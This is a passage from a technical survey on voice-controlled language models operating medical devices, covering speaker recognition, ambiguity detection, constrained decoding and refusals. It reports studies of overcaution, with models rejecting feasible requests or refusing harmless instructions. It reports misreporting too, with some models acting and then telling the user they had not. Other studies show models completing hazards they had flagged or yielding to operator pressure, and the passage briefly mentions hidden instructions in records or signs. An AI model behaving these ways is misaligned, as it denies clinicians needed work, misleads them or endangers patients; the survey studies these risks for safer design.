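In *Communication System Using Natural Language for Robotic Laparoscope Guidance*, Pan, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) therefore added speaker recognition to a robot that holds the camera during keyhole surgery. One model identifies the speaker, and the robot acts only on commands from the responsible clinician. A language model interprets each command using the ones before it. Pan and colleagues note that a clinician's authority to request a task may depend on rank or specialty. Zhou's software assigns roles to its users but lets every role control devices.

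*A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration using speech recognition* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, in a system that verifies spoken answers to the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. Each team member first records several sentences. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and the system averages these lists to make that person's template. When someone speaks, the system converts the speech into a new list, compares it with the templates, and accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold rejects the wrong speaker more often, but also the right one.

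With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, both were about 3.1% in simulated operating rooms. A device would then ignore about one in 32 of the surgeon's commands and accept about one in 32 from someone else. The system worked at distances of up to 1.5 metres and with background noise of 60 decibels. Shi and colleagues cite typical operating-room levels of 51 to 79 decibels, with peaks of 95 to 100 or more from orthopaedic saws and drills.

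The system also handles unclear words separately from uncertainty about who is speaking. If the voice matches but the words are unclear, it asks the person to repeat them. If the words are right but come from someone in the wrong role, it withholds approval and prompts again.

Speaker recognition does not show whether the surgeon is talking to the device or to a nurse. It could also block a "stop" command from a nurse who sees a problem, so a designer might restrict who can start a movement but let anyone stop it.

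### Testing whether the meaning is clear

A correctly transcribed command from the right person can still be unclear. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) gives the example "Adjust the position slightly and proceed," which does not specify what to move, how far, or what to do next. The paper's detector is meant to catch such commands before a robot acts.

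Five evaluators, each a language model with its own prompt, score the command from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One works through the command step by step. The others look for unclear language, missing context, gaps in the procedure, and ambiguities that could endanger the patient.

The detector then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with cases that people have already labelled. Davila and colleagues labelled 40 commands as ambiguous or non-ambiguous for this purpose. These are the calibration cases. For each of the two classes, the detector calculates how unusual the new command would be:

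nonconformity = |m − c| + 0.5 × v

Here m is the mean of the five scores, v is their variance, and c is the average of m among the calibration cases in that class. Disagreement between the evaluators makes v larger, so the command looks unusual for both classes. Davila and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 after preliminary tests. The detector turns each nonconformity score into a p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

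There are n calibration cases in the class, and k of them are at least as unusual as the new command. A low p-value means that the command does not fit the class. With the significance level set at 0.1, there are three possible outcomes:

- **Ambiguous:** only the p-value for the ambiguous class is above 0.1.
- **Non-ambiguous:** only the p-value for the non-ambiguous class is above 0.1.
- **Uncertain:** both p-values are above 0.1, or neither is.

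The robot can act on a non-ambiguous command. The other two outcomes can trigger a question to the surgeon.

In an invented example with 20 calibration cases in each class, the evaluators give a command scores of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 4, so the mean is 6 and the variance is 2.5. The calibration averages are 6.5 for ambiguous commands and 2 for non-ambiguous ones.

| | Ambiguous class | Non-ambiguous class |
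|---|---|---|
| Nonconformity | 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 | 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 |
| Calibration cases at least as unusual | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| p-value | 9/21 = 0.43 | 1/21 = 0.05 |

Only the ambiguous class has a p-value above 0.1, so the detector labels the command ambiguous. If two of the non-ambiguous calibration cases had been at least as unusual as this command, the p-value for the non-ambiguous class would have been 3/21, or 0.14, and the outcome would have been "uncertain". With so few calibration cases, one or two labels can change the result.

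The variance also matters when only one evaluator finds a problem. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 have a mean of 2.6, which looks fairly clear, but their variance of 12.8 adds 6.4 to both nonconformity scores. This usually makes the outcome "uncertain", so a warning from the safety evaluator alone can still lead to a question.

#### How well the detector worked

Davila and colleagues tested the detector on 20 ambiguous and 20 non-ambiguous commands, using two models that are small by current standards. It classified 70% correctly with Llama 3.2 11B and 82.5% with Gemma 3 12B. With either model, it caught only three of the five safety-critical ambiguities, though five cases are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

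The paper gives two conflicting counts of the ambiguous commands each model caught. According to the text, Llama caught 16 of 20 and Gemma 17. The results for the separate types of ambiguity add up to 12 for Llama and 16 for Gemma. Those results also imply that Llama classified 16 non-ambiguous commands correctly and Gemma 17, so the two classes may be swapped in the text. If so, overall accuracy would stay the same, but Llama would have missed eight ambiguous commands instead of four.

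Davila and colleagues also never state that the 40 test commands were different from the 40 calibration commands, so it is unclear whether the two sets were the same. This matters because conformal prediction guarantees that, if new commands come from the same source as the calibration cases, it will wrongly rule out a command's true class no more than 10% of the time. On average, at most two of 20 ambiguous commands should therefore pass as non-ambiguous.

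If the calibration and test sets were the same, the test provides no evidence about new commands. Each test command would also be a calibration case, so the p-value for its true class could never fall below 2/21, or 0.095. Only the most unusual command in each class could get a value that low, so at most one ambiguous command could pass as non-ambiguous. The number of reported misses is higher than that. Either the sets were different, or the misses include "uncertain" outcomes, which would have led to a question in practice. Until this is settled, 10% is not a reliable limit on how many ambiguous commands get through.

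Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, later added images from the surgical camera. If a surgeon says only "cut", the system checks which tools are in view and what each can do. It resolved 35 of 60 ambiguous commands, failed on 9 and marked 16 as uncertain. This time the 120 calibration cases were separate from the test cases. However, an image could clarify every test command, while the calibration set contained no such commands, a mismatch the guarantee does not cover either.

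### When to ask and when to act

Language models often guess when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that call functions tended to invent missing arguments. If a physician said "move the table" without giving a distance, such a model might make one up. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone did not solve the problem, because models then asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions.

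A developer can instead set a rule for when to ask. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty exceeds the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible meaning. If "zoom in" has two equally likely meanings, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of the two has a 90% probability, it is 0.47 bits. The penalty for interrupting rises after each question and then gradually falls, so the robot does not ask too often. In surgery, this would make the robot more likely to guess when a second unclear command comes soon after the first.

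*PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, higher than the 0.5 for a robot that asks one question per step and is always right. This scoring may suit household tasks, but a surgeon would not want a robot that is wrong 40% of the time.

Neither formula includes the harm a wrong guess would do. For a medical device, it makes more sense to ask the surgeon for clarification when the expected harm from guessing is greater than the harm from waiting. A 10% chance of enlarging the wrong image doesn't justify a question, because the surgeon will see the mistake and can undo it, but the same chance of moving the table the wrong way does if the patient has a needle in the liver. When the command might be "stop", waiting is usually more dangerous than guessing.

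The model should also ask clarifying questions early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that, in long computer tasks, clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. None of the leading models tested naturally asked at the best time. On a medical device, even the first step may be impossible to undo, so the model should ask before any device operation.

In Park and colleagues' system, a user who repeats a command has to say the wake word and wait through the four seconds of silence again. This adds about six seconds, not counting the time to speak the command and the model's processing time. A developer could shorten the delay by having the system ask a specific question, such as "CT images or 3D model?", and accept the answer without another wake word.

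Asking users questions can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Those participants spent less time checking the answers and accepted 52% of the answers that contained a planted mistake, compared with 39% in the other group. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Surgeons may behave differently, but one who has just answered a question about a table movement may also check the resulting call less carefully.

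## Forcing the model's output to be a valid call

Once the command is clear, the model has to turn it into a function call that matches the schema. To keep malformed calls from reaching the device, developers can ask for the right format in the prompt, check the output afterwards, or block invalid text as the model generates it.

### Asking for a format in the prompt

*Large language model-driven natural language interaction control framework for single-operator bimanual teleoperation* (Fei, Xue and colleagues, 2025) relies on the prompt to keep the model's output valid. The system, which has uses in remote surgery, lets one person move a robotic arm by hand while controlling a second by voice. GPT-3.5-turbo chooses among six skills for the second arm, such as mirroring the first arm or fetching an object. The prompt lists the skills and specifies an answer in JSON, the text format used in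 the ventilator example, with one field for the skill and another for an explanation to the operator. If no skill fits, the prompt instructs the model to leave the skill field empty and explain that it will take no action. The command "stop" bypasses the model.

Ten people used the assistant to move a large object in a simulator and succeeded 63% of the time on average. Based on the improvements Fei and colleagues report, the success rate was about 18% when one person moved both arms by hand and 37% when two people moved one arm each. These figures support voice control of a second arm, but they don't measure how often the model broke the requested format.

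Chen and colleagues counted malformed outputs in their MRI system. In 860 tests with guidance documents, GPT-4 produced three, and each one prevented a scanner operation. It produced none in 525 tests without the documents. They suggest that the extra text can make the model deviate from the format, but the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.293). Zero failures in 525 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is higher than the 0.35% they saw with the documents.

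If 0.35% of calls are malformed and each procedure needs 30 commands, about one procedure in ten would include a malformed call. The physician could usually just repeat the command, but losing a "stop" command would be more serious.

### Checking the output and trying again

Software can check each call before the device receives it. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) applies three rules:

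- The function must be in the defined set.
- The arguments must be the ones the schema defines, with none of the required ones missing.
- Each value must have the right type, such as a whole number or a piece of text.

If a call fails, the software can reject it and tell the clinician that nothing has happened, or ask the model to try again. Each retry adds delay, so the developer has to limit the number of retries. Otherwise, a clinician could wait indefinitely for a valid call.

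Retrying is fairly safe when the model has left out a bracket but riskier when a value is out of range. If the software returns the message "value must be at least 21", the model may change the value to 21, whatever the clinician said. It would be safer for the software to report out-of-range values to the clinician.

### Constrained decoding

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token from these. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks:

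1. Before generation starts, software converts the schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid call.
2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next in a valid call.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

For a permitted token t, the new probability is:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s)

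The sum covers every permitted token s. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes this method using a context-free grammar, which can represent data nested to any depth. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes Outlines, an open-source tool that uses a finite state machine instead. A finite state machine is a simpler set of rules, but it is enough for most device calls.

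#### An example with two functions

Suppose a ventilator has two functions. `set_fio2` takes a whole number from 21 to 100, and `silence_alarm` takes no arguments. To keep the example short, the calls leave out the ventilator's identifier, and each function name, digit and fixed piece of punctuation counts as one token. The clinician asks for 45 percent oxygen.

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
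|---|---|
| Nothing | `{"name": "` |
| `{"name": "` | `set_fio2` or `silence_alarm` |
| `{"name": "set_fio2` | `", "value": ` |
| `{"name": "set_fio2", "value": ` | Any digit from 1 to 9 |
| `{"name": "set_fio2", "value": 4` | Any digit from 0 to 9 |
| `{"name": "set_fio2", "value": 45` | `}` |

The number can't end after the 4, because 4 is below the minimum. It has to end after 45, because a third digit would take it above 100.

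Suppose that at the second step the model gives `set_fio2` a probability of 60% and `silence_alarm` 2%. The other 38% goes to functions that do not exist, such as `set_oxygen`. The software sets those probabilities to zero and divides the other two by 0.62, so `set_fio2` rises to 97% and `silence_alarm` to 3%.

In OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow them matched the schema 93% of the time. Constrained decoding raised this to 100%. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists errors that the method prevents, including prose in place of a call, an invented function name, and an argument spelled `PerPage` instead of `perPage`.

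### What a valid call can still get wrong

If the grammar is complete, every finished call names a known function and has all the required arguments, with the correct types and permitted values. The function or the value can still be wrong. For example, the model could respond to a request for oxygen with a valid call to `silence_alarm`.

The call can also go to the wrong patient. If the schema lists the identifiers of the connected ventilators, the model can't invent one, but it can still pick the wrong one. Such a list would rule out some of the invented addresses in Gerlach and Fischer's gateway tests, though not the contradictory fields. The list should contain device identifiers, not patients' names, because Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that stored schemas do not have the same privacy protections as the conversation.

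Such errors also appear in tests. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* lists constrained calls that had a valid format, function name and argument types, but that the official scoring software rejected because some argument values were wrong.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared methods on 100 instructions that each came with a schema. Models answered correctly most often with a grammar made from the instruction's schema, less often with one that only required valid JSON, and least often with no constraint.

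#### When a limit hides an error

A limit inside the grammar can make a mistake harder to notice. Suppose the speech recogniser turns "fifty percent" into "fifteen percent". An ordinary range check would reject 15, and the clinician would learn that something had gone wrong.

In the example above, constrained decoding makes 15 impossible to generate. Once the model has produced the digit 1, the only number it can complete is 100, so the ventilator would receive a valid call for pure oxygen. Many models use tokens that cover several digits, so the final number might differ, but constrained decoding would still prevent the out-of-range value that would have revealed the error.

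For a setting like this, a developer could let the grammar accept any whole number and enforce the limits in code that can reject the call. The grammar would still prevent malformed calls, and the clinician would learn of any impossible value.

### What providers' strict modes enforce

Commercial providers offer constrained decoding for function calls as a "strict" mode. Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for example, guarantees a valid function name and arguments that match the schema. But these modes support only part of the schema language, and they often don't support numerical limits.

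Anthropic's strict mode does not support minimum or maximum values. Its helper software can remove these limits from the schema, put them in the argument's description, and check the answer afterwards. AWS lists the same limitation for its service. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* supports limits, but not for fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its staff's usual phrasing could not use these limits. One workaround is to list every permitted value, which for oxygen means 80 numbers.

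There are several other exceptions:

- Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of listed values, so the receiving code should ignore differences in capitals.
- With both Anthropic and OpenAI, a refusal or a length limit can leave output that does not match the schema. The software should check why the model stopped before using the call.
- According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, one of its interfaces leaves strict mode off by default. Another falls back to ordinary function calling if it can't adapt the schema, unless the developer has explicitly requested strict mode.
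- Anthropic allows 20 strict functions per request. The MRI scanner's 14 would fit, but the 21 in the USPilot ultrasound robot would not.

Converting a schema into a grammar also takes time. When OpenAI introduced its strict mode, the first request with a typical schema took up to 10 seconds longer, and a complex one could take a minute. Anthropic keeps a grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so the first command after a weekend without use could be slow. Changing the set of functions can also force a new conversion, which is a problem for a system that removes `moveTable` while a sequence is running. The developer can convert each version of the set before the procedure or, with OpenAI and Google, keep the full list of functions and specify which ones the model may call at the moment.

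A hospital that runs its own model has to choose and test the constraint software itself. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six such systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found large differences in which schema features each supported, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes.

A badly matched constraint can stop the model from calling functions at all. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes tests by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a schema blocked the angle bracket that some models use to begin a call. Every open model they tested stopped making calls.

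### The forced-choice problem

The two-function grammar doesn't allow any output that means "none of these". If the clinician says, "Set the breathing rate to 20," an unconstrained model might answer that it has no function for this, but the grammar forces the model to begin its output with a brace and then name one of the two functions.

If the model gives 96% of its probability to a nonexistent `set_breathing_rate`, 3% to `set_fio2` and 1% to `silence_alarm`, the software rescales the last two to 75% and 25%. `set_fio2` then becomes the probable result, although the model gave it only 3%. The value 20 is below the minimum for oxygen, so the call might set it to 21%, the amount in ordinary air. A patient who needed extra oxygen would lose it because of a command about breathing rate.

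The remedy is to add a function that does nothing to the device:

```
{"name": "no_action",
 "reason": "There is no function for breathing rate"}
```

The software can read the reason aloud, so the clinician knows that the ventilator has not changed. The empty function in Fei and colleagues' prompt has the same purpose.

Even in strict mode, OpenAI's default setting lets the model make no call, while the "required" setting makes it call at least one function. Google's *Function calling* describes a similar choice between "ANY" mode, which always produces a function call, and "VALIDATED" mode, which allows either a call that fits the schema or ordinary text. A developer who uses "required" or "ANY" to get more consistent output needs to include a function that takes no action.

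Arguments can cause the same problem. OpenAI's strict mode requires every argument to be present, so if the clinician says "move the table out" and the distance must be a number, the model has to make one up. When Chen and colleagues gave their MRI system vague commands, it sometimes chose a distance and sometimes asked for one. A developer can allow `null` to mean that the clinician gave no distance, and have the software ask for one.

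#### How the constraint affects declining

Adding a no-action option makes it possible to decline, but it doesn't ensure that a model will do so when it should. Lee tested whether constrained decoding itself makes declining less likely. The test used 200 requests, each in two versions. In one, a suitable tool was among the ten on offer. In the other it was missing, and the correct answer was "None". The models first answered freely, in up to 256 tokens, and then under a grammar that allowed only the ten names or "None". These are the results in English for three small versions of Qwen3:

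| Model size (parameters) | Correctly declined, free | Correctly declined, constrained | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 4 billion | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

The constraint made all three models better at naming the right tool. Most of the largest model's gain came from ending the answer after one line, which the grammar does in addition to forcing a valid call. In English, the constraint also made all three models correctly decline less often. In Korean, the mid-sized model's rate of correct declines fell about as much as in English, while the other two models showed no clear change.

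The grammar mainly fixed answers that the scoring software could not read. Compared with unconstrained answers cut off after one line, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct "None" answers, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer.

The leading models are much larger than these and may lose less. But a test that counts only valid calls would have missed the loss, so developers who use constrained decoding should also measure how often the system correctly makes no call. It might help to let the model first answer freely whether any function fits, and apply the grammar only when it generates the call.

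## Refusing commands that are out of scope or harmful

A system may need to decline a command for different reasons. Sometimes no function fits, as with the command to raise the breathing rate. Sometimes a function fits but the request is improper, as when a visitor tells the ventilator to silence its alarm so that he can sleep. And sometimes a routine request is dangerous because of the situation, as when someone says "Move the table out" in an MRI room while the patient's infusion line is caught on the scanner.

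A filter placed before the model can refuse a command based only on its wording. The model can also compare the command with its list of functions and with any information it has about the device and the patient. Code that runs after the model can reject the function call it produces.

### Filters placed before the model

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based filter for CareConnect, an assistant that books medical appointments. The filter compares each message with lists of patterns in English and Arabic. If a patient mentions chest pain, it sends a fixed reply about getting emergency help. If a patient asks for a diagnosis or advice on medication, it sends a fixed refusal. The language model never receives these messages, so a patient cannot use them to override the refusal.

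CareConnect handled 144 of 150 safety scenarios correctly (96%). Hasan and colleagues do not explain the six failures. The scenarios were synthetic, and real patients may use wording that the patterns miss.

The same method could block device commands that are never appropriate, such as "disable all the alarms". It is less useful when whether to allow a command depends on the speaker or the patient. A rule against silencing an alarm would stop the tired visitor, but it would also stop an anaesthetist who has already dealt with the cause. A classifier like the one in Zhou's operating-room software handles more varied wording, but Zhou's was built to discard chatter and has no category for improper commands.

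### When no function fits

Whether a command is out of scope depends on the installation. A language model's training covers ventilators in general, but not which functions a developer has connected to a particular one. In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to give the model that information.

Their assistant works with a headset that records the brain's electrical activity (EEG) through seven electrodes, all towards the back of the head. Ordinary software analyses the recordings. The model can choose from a fixed list of analyses and explain the results, but it cannot change the numbers. The team wrote 36 questions, each with one of four correct answers:

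- Supported: the system can do it. For example, it can leave two trials out of an analysis without changing the original file.
- Conditional: the system can do part of it, or can do it with a stated limitation. It can measure certain brain rhythms while someone listens to sounds, but it cannot attribute them to the hearing area of the brain.
- Unsupported: the hardware or the science rules it out. The headset cannot recognise emotions from activity at the front of the head, because it has no electrodes there.
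- Not implemented: the software has no such feature. One question asked whether the system could slow a medical robot whenever a mental-load score passed 75.

Two models, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6, answered every question with four different amounts of background information. That gave 72 answers for each amount.

| Background information | Correct answer | Feasible requests rejected | Infeasible requests accepted |
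|---|---|---|---|
| General EEG instructions | 58.3% | 20 of 34 | 0 of 38 |
| Description of the headset | 70.8% | 12 of 34 | 0 of 38 |
| Headset and software | 76.4% | 8 of 34 | 1 of 38 |
| Headset, software, scientific limits and example cases | 79.2% | 6 of 34 | 1 of 38 |

Xu and colleagues report that rejections of feasible requests fell from 27.8% to 8.3% of all 72 answers. Only 34 of the answers concerned feasible requests, and among those, rejections fell from 59% to 18%.

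With only general instructions, the models accepted no infeasible requests, but they also rejected most of the requests the system could carry out. Surgeons would soon stop using a voice assistant that behaved this way. A test that counted only wrongly accepted requests would still have given the models a perfect score.

Even with the full background, the models called a conditional request simply "supported" in seven answers, omitting the limitation. The example cases and scientific limits added little. Without them, one more answer out of 72 met a stricter standard, which required the key facts and no false claims. The team wrote the questions from its own documentation and ran each one only once per model, so small differences mean little.

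#### Results from general benchmarks

General tests of function calling cover many more requests, and one of the most cited is the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In its irrelevance category, none of the available functions can help with the request, so the correct response is to make no call. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that leading models from around the start of 2026 correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and open-source models 62.5%.

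A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers cannot tell from how well the model forms calls whether it will refuse out-of-scope commands. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B produced correct calls about equally often (54.5% and 55.5%). But when no function applied, Mistral made no call in 46% of cases, compared with 79% for Llama and 91.5% for Qwen3-8B.

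Further training can also weaken a model's ability to decline requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a small model declined 213 of 240 irrelevant requests before additional training and 180 afterwards. A filter meant to remove unhelpful refusals from the training data had also removed examples of correct refusals. A hospital that trains a model on its staff's usual commands should therefore include some commands that the model has to decline.

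Scores also depend on how well the wrong function's arguments match the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, offering each a single function that could not serve the request. The models called a randomly chosen function at most 0.16% of the time. They called a function with a different purpose between 10.5% and 41.9% of the time when its arguments matched the details in the request. For example, a model asked whether a PlayStation game was on sale in Canada might call a function for Nintendo games, because that function also takes a title and a region. With more matching arguments, the highest rate rose to 90.4%.

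The breathing-rate command can mislead a model in the same way, because it contains a number and `set_fio2` needs one. When Liu and colleagues replaced one of a function's arguments with one that did not match the request, wrong calls fell by 58% in one model and 83% in another. Naming the ventilator's argument `oxygen_percent` instead of `value` might therefore help a little. Developers should also test their systems with commands that resemble supported ones, such as commands for settings that the ventilator has but the action set leaves out.

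Larger models do better, but their results vary widely. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on pairs of office-style tasks. In some pairs, one version came with every tool the task needed and the other lacked one. A model passed if it completed the first version and declined the second. On these pairs, pass rates averaged 67% and ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Missing tools were the easiest of the eight problems in the test. Across all eight, models were no better at declining tasks that would change something than tasks that only asked for information.

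In 2.6% of the runs in which a model should have declined, it carried out the action and then reported to the user that it had not. Clinicians need to be able to rely on a message such as "I have not moved the table", so the software should generate these messages from the device's reported state instead of from the model's account.

A high leaderboard rank does not show that a model declines when it should. One part of the Berkeley benchmark removes a function or a necessary value at one point in a conversation to test whether the model will ask for it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring software skips that point. They rescored 223 pairs of requests, each with one complete request and one with something missing. The seven models withheld the function call in 52% to 78% of the incomplete cases.

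GPT-5.4 was the best at telling complete requests from incomplete ones, yet it came sixth of seven on the official score for the incomplete ones. When Liu and Han added one line telling it not to ask questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decisions about when to act did not measurably improve. Telling another model, Gemma 4 31B, to ask before guessing raised the share of incomplete requests on which it held back from 59.2% to 70.9%, though it also acted slightly less often on complete requests.

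### When the request is improper

Declining a request because no function fits is different from refusing it because it is harmful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count "I don't have a tool for that" as a refusal, because the model has not objected to the harm. If a developer later added the missing function, the model might use it.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether 72 models would refuse harmful instructions while controlling an imaginary robot in a patient's room. Each model received a description of the room, which contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and a list of 11 robot skills, such as going to a location or picking up an object. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an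 emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. The model could refuse or choose skills for the robot to carry out, and software simulated the robot's actions. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of their responses. The best model did so in 6.3% and the worst in 98.1%. Newer and larger models tended to do better. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is a problem for hospitals, because privacy rules may lead them to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

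Most families of models refused instructions to manipulate medical devices less often than instructions to steal or destroy things. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that this is because device instructions can look like legitimate clinical commands. One instruction was for the robot to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine immediately, which could be a proper order from a doctor. GPT-5, which checked the instructions, flagged only 13 of the 30 in this category as violating the principle on patient welfare.

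An instruction may be improper only because the speaker has no authority to give it, and its wording does not show this. A system that recognises speakers and stores their permissions therefore has a much better basis for refusing than a model that receives only the words.

#### Attempts to improve refusal

Extra medical training did not reliably reduce violations. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than their general counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

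They also tried a simple defence on the 17 models that had violated the principles more than 80% of the time. It adds reminders to be a responsible AI before and after the instruction. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, still far too high for use with patients. With the reminders, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused nearly everything, including 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

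To measure over-refusal, the researchers rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average. Across all the models, those with fewer violations did not refuse more of the harmless instructions. But within the Claude and Gemini families, versions with fewer violations tended to over-refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions. One automated judge assessed the responses, and the researchers spot-checked 45 of them, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real robot would do harm.

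#### Refusing in text and refusing while in control

Most safety tests take place in conversation, and the results may not carry over to a model that controls equipment. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models harmful instructions, both in text and when the models controlled a robot. The models refused 73% of the instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% with a simulated two-armed robot. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

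When models did refuse, it was often because they were unsure what an object was, not because the action would cause harm. Better cameras or clearer labels could therefore make these models refuse less often.

### When an ordinary request is dangerous

In *SayDo* (2026), Benjamin Alt tested requests that contain nothing objectionable but are dangerous because of the surroundings. For example, an operator asks a laboratory robot to prepare a buffer solution, but the two bottles it would mix contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together release chlorine gas. Six of the eleven tasks are set in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. None involves a patient or a medical device.

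Each task has six versions. In the simplest, the model answers a question in a chat about what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it controls a simulated robot arm one call at a time, using camera images. Every version includes the information that reveals the danger. If the model declines, a scripted operator urges it to continue up to three times, without adding information about the hazard.

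Across six models, the share of attempts that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The three open-weight models caused the increase:

| Open-weight model | Hazardous action in chat | Hazardous action with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the hazardous action in at most 10% of attempts in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11% to 31%. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a closed model stopped refusing once it controlled the robot. The two studies used different models and different kinds of danger, so it is unclear whether newer closed models have improved or the tasks explain the difference. A developer has to test the exact model and interface the device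 will use.

#### Noticing a hazard and acting anyway

In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, so failure to notice the danger explains only part of the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that the bleach and acid would produce chlorine gas, decided to pour anyway, and mentioned the gas in its final report. If a model controlling a medical device warns of a hazard after it has moved the table, the warning is too late to stop the movement.

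Pressure from the operator accounted for 41% of the unsafe attempts. When a model gave way, it did so after the first reassurance about three quarters of the time. One such reassurance was that the reagent fridge was fine for a sample containing Salmonella. With the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 attempts, but it gave way to the operator in another 54. The GPT models never gave way, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the robot. Some of those failures followed a movement that the simulated arm could not complete, so not all of them were due to caution.

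A hurried clinician may well say "it's fine, carry on", and will often be right, since they may have examined the patient or changed the plan. But a general reassurance does not show that they have noticed the particular danger. Alt suggests that anyone giving an override should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and that the system should have rules about who can give one.

#### Information that the model lacks

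Alt's models always had the information they needed to spot the danger, but models that control medical devices often will not. For example, none of the state readers in Chen and colleagues' MRI system reports whether there is a needle in the patient's liver. Unless the physician mentions the needle, the model has no basis for refusing a request to move the table.

Giving the model more information creates a different risk. Instructions hidden in a patient's record, in text from a device or on a sign in view of a camera can mislead the model into doing something the clinician never requested. Nakao and Takemoto cite studies of such attacks, and so does Alt. A developer can tell the model to treat this text only as data, but the model may still follow the hidden instructions.

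### Why designers do not rely on refusal alone

A model's refusals are useful mainly against dangers that nobody anticipated. A developer could write a rule against mixing bleach with acid, but not one for every dangerous combination of objects, patients and requests. In the kitchen and laboratory tests, the models often identified such combinations from ordinary descriptions. A model can also give a reason for refusing, which lets the clinician correct a misunderstanding or notice a mistake.

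Whether a model refuses a command depends on the model, the interface, the wording and the operator's persistence. A hospital that replaces its model with a newer version cannot assume that the new one will refuse the same commands, and it cannot test every possible phrasing.

Over-refusal also makes correct refusals less effective. Suppose a model should refuse one command in 100, and it refuses 90% of those and 2% of the proper commands. In 1,000 commands, it would refuse 9 of the 10 improper ones and about 20 of the 990 proper ones, so more than two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. The assumed 2% is well below the 11.9% average in the health attendant tests. Clinicians would learn to insist when a model refuses, and some models comply when people insist.

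If a model raises a concern about a call, the software should stop the call and show the concern to the clinician, since the models in Alt's tests often noticed the danger and acted anyway. The software should check other calls just as strictly, because the model may have missed a hazard or lacked the information to recognize it.

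## Checking every call against limits, device state and priority rules

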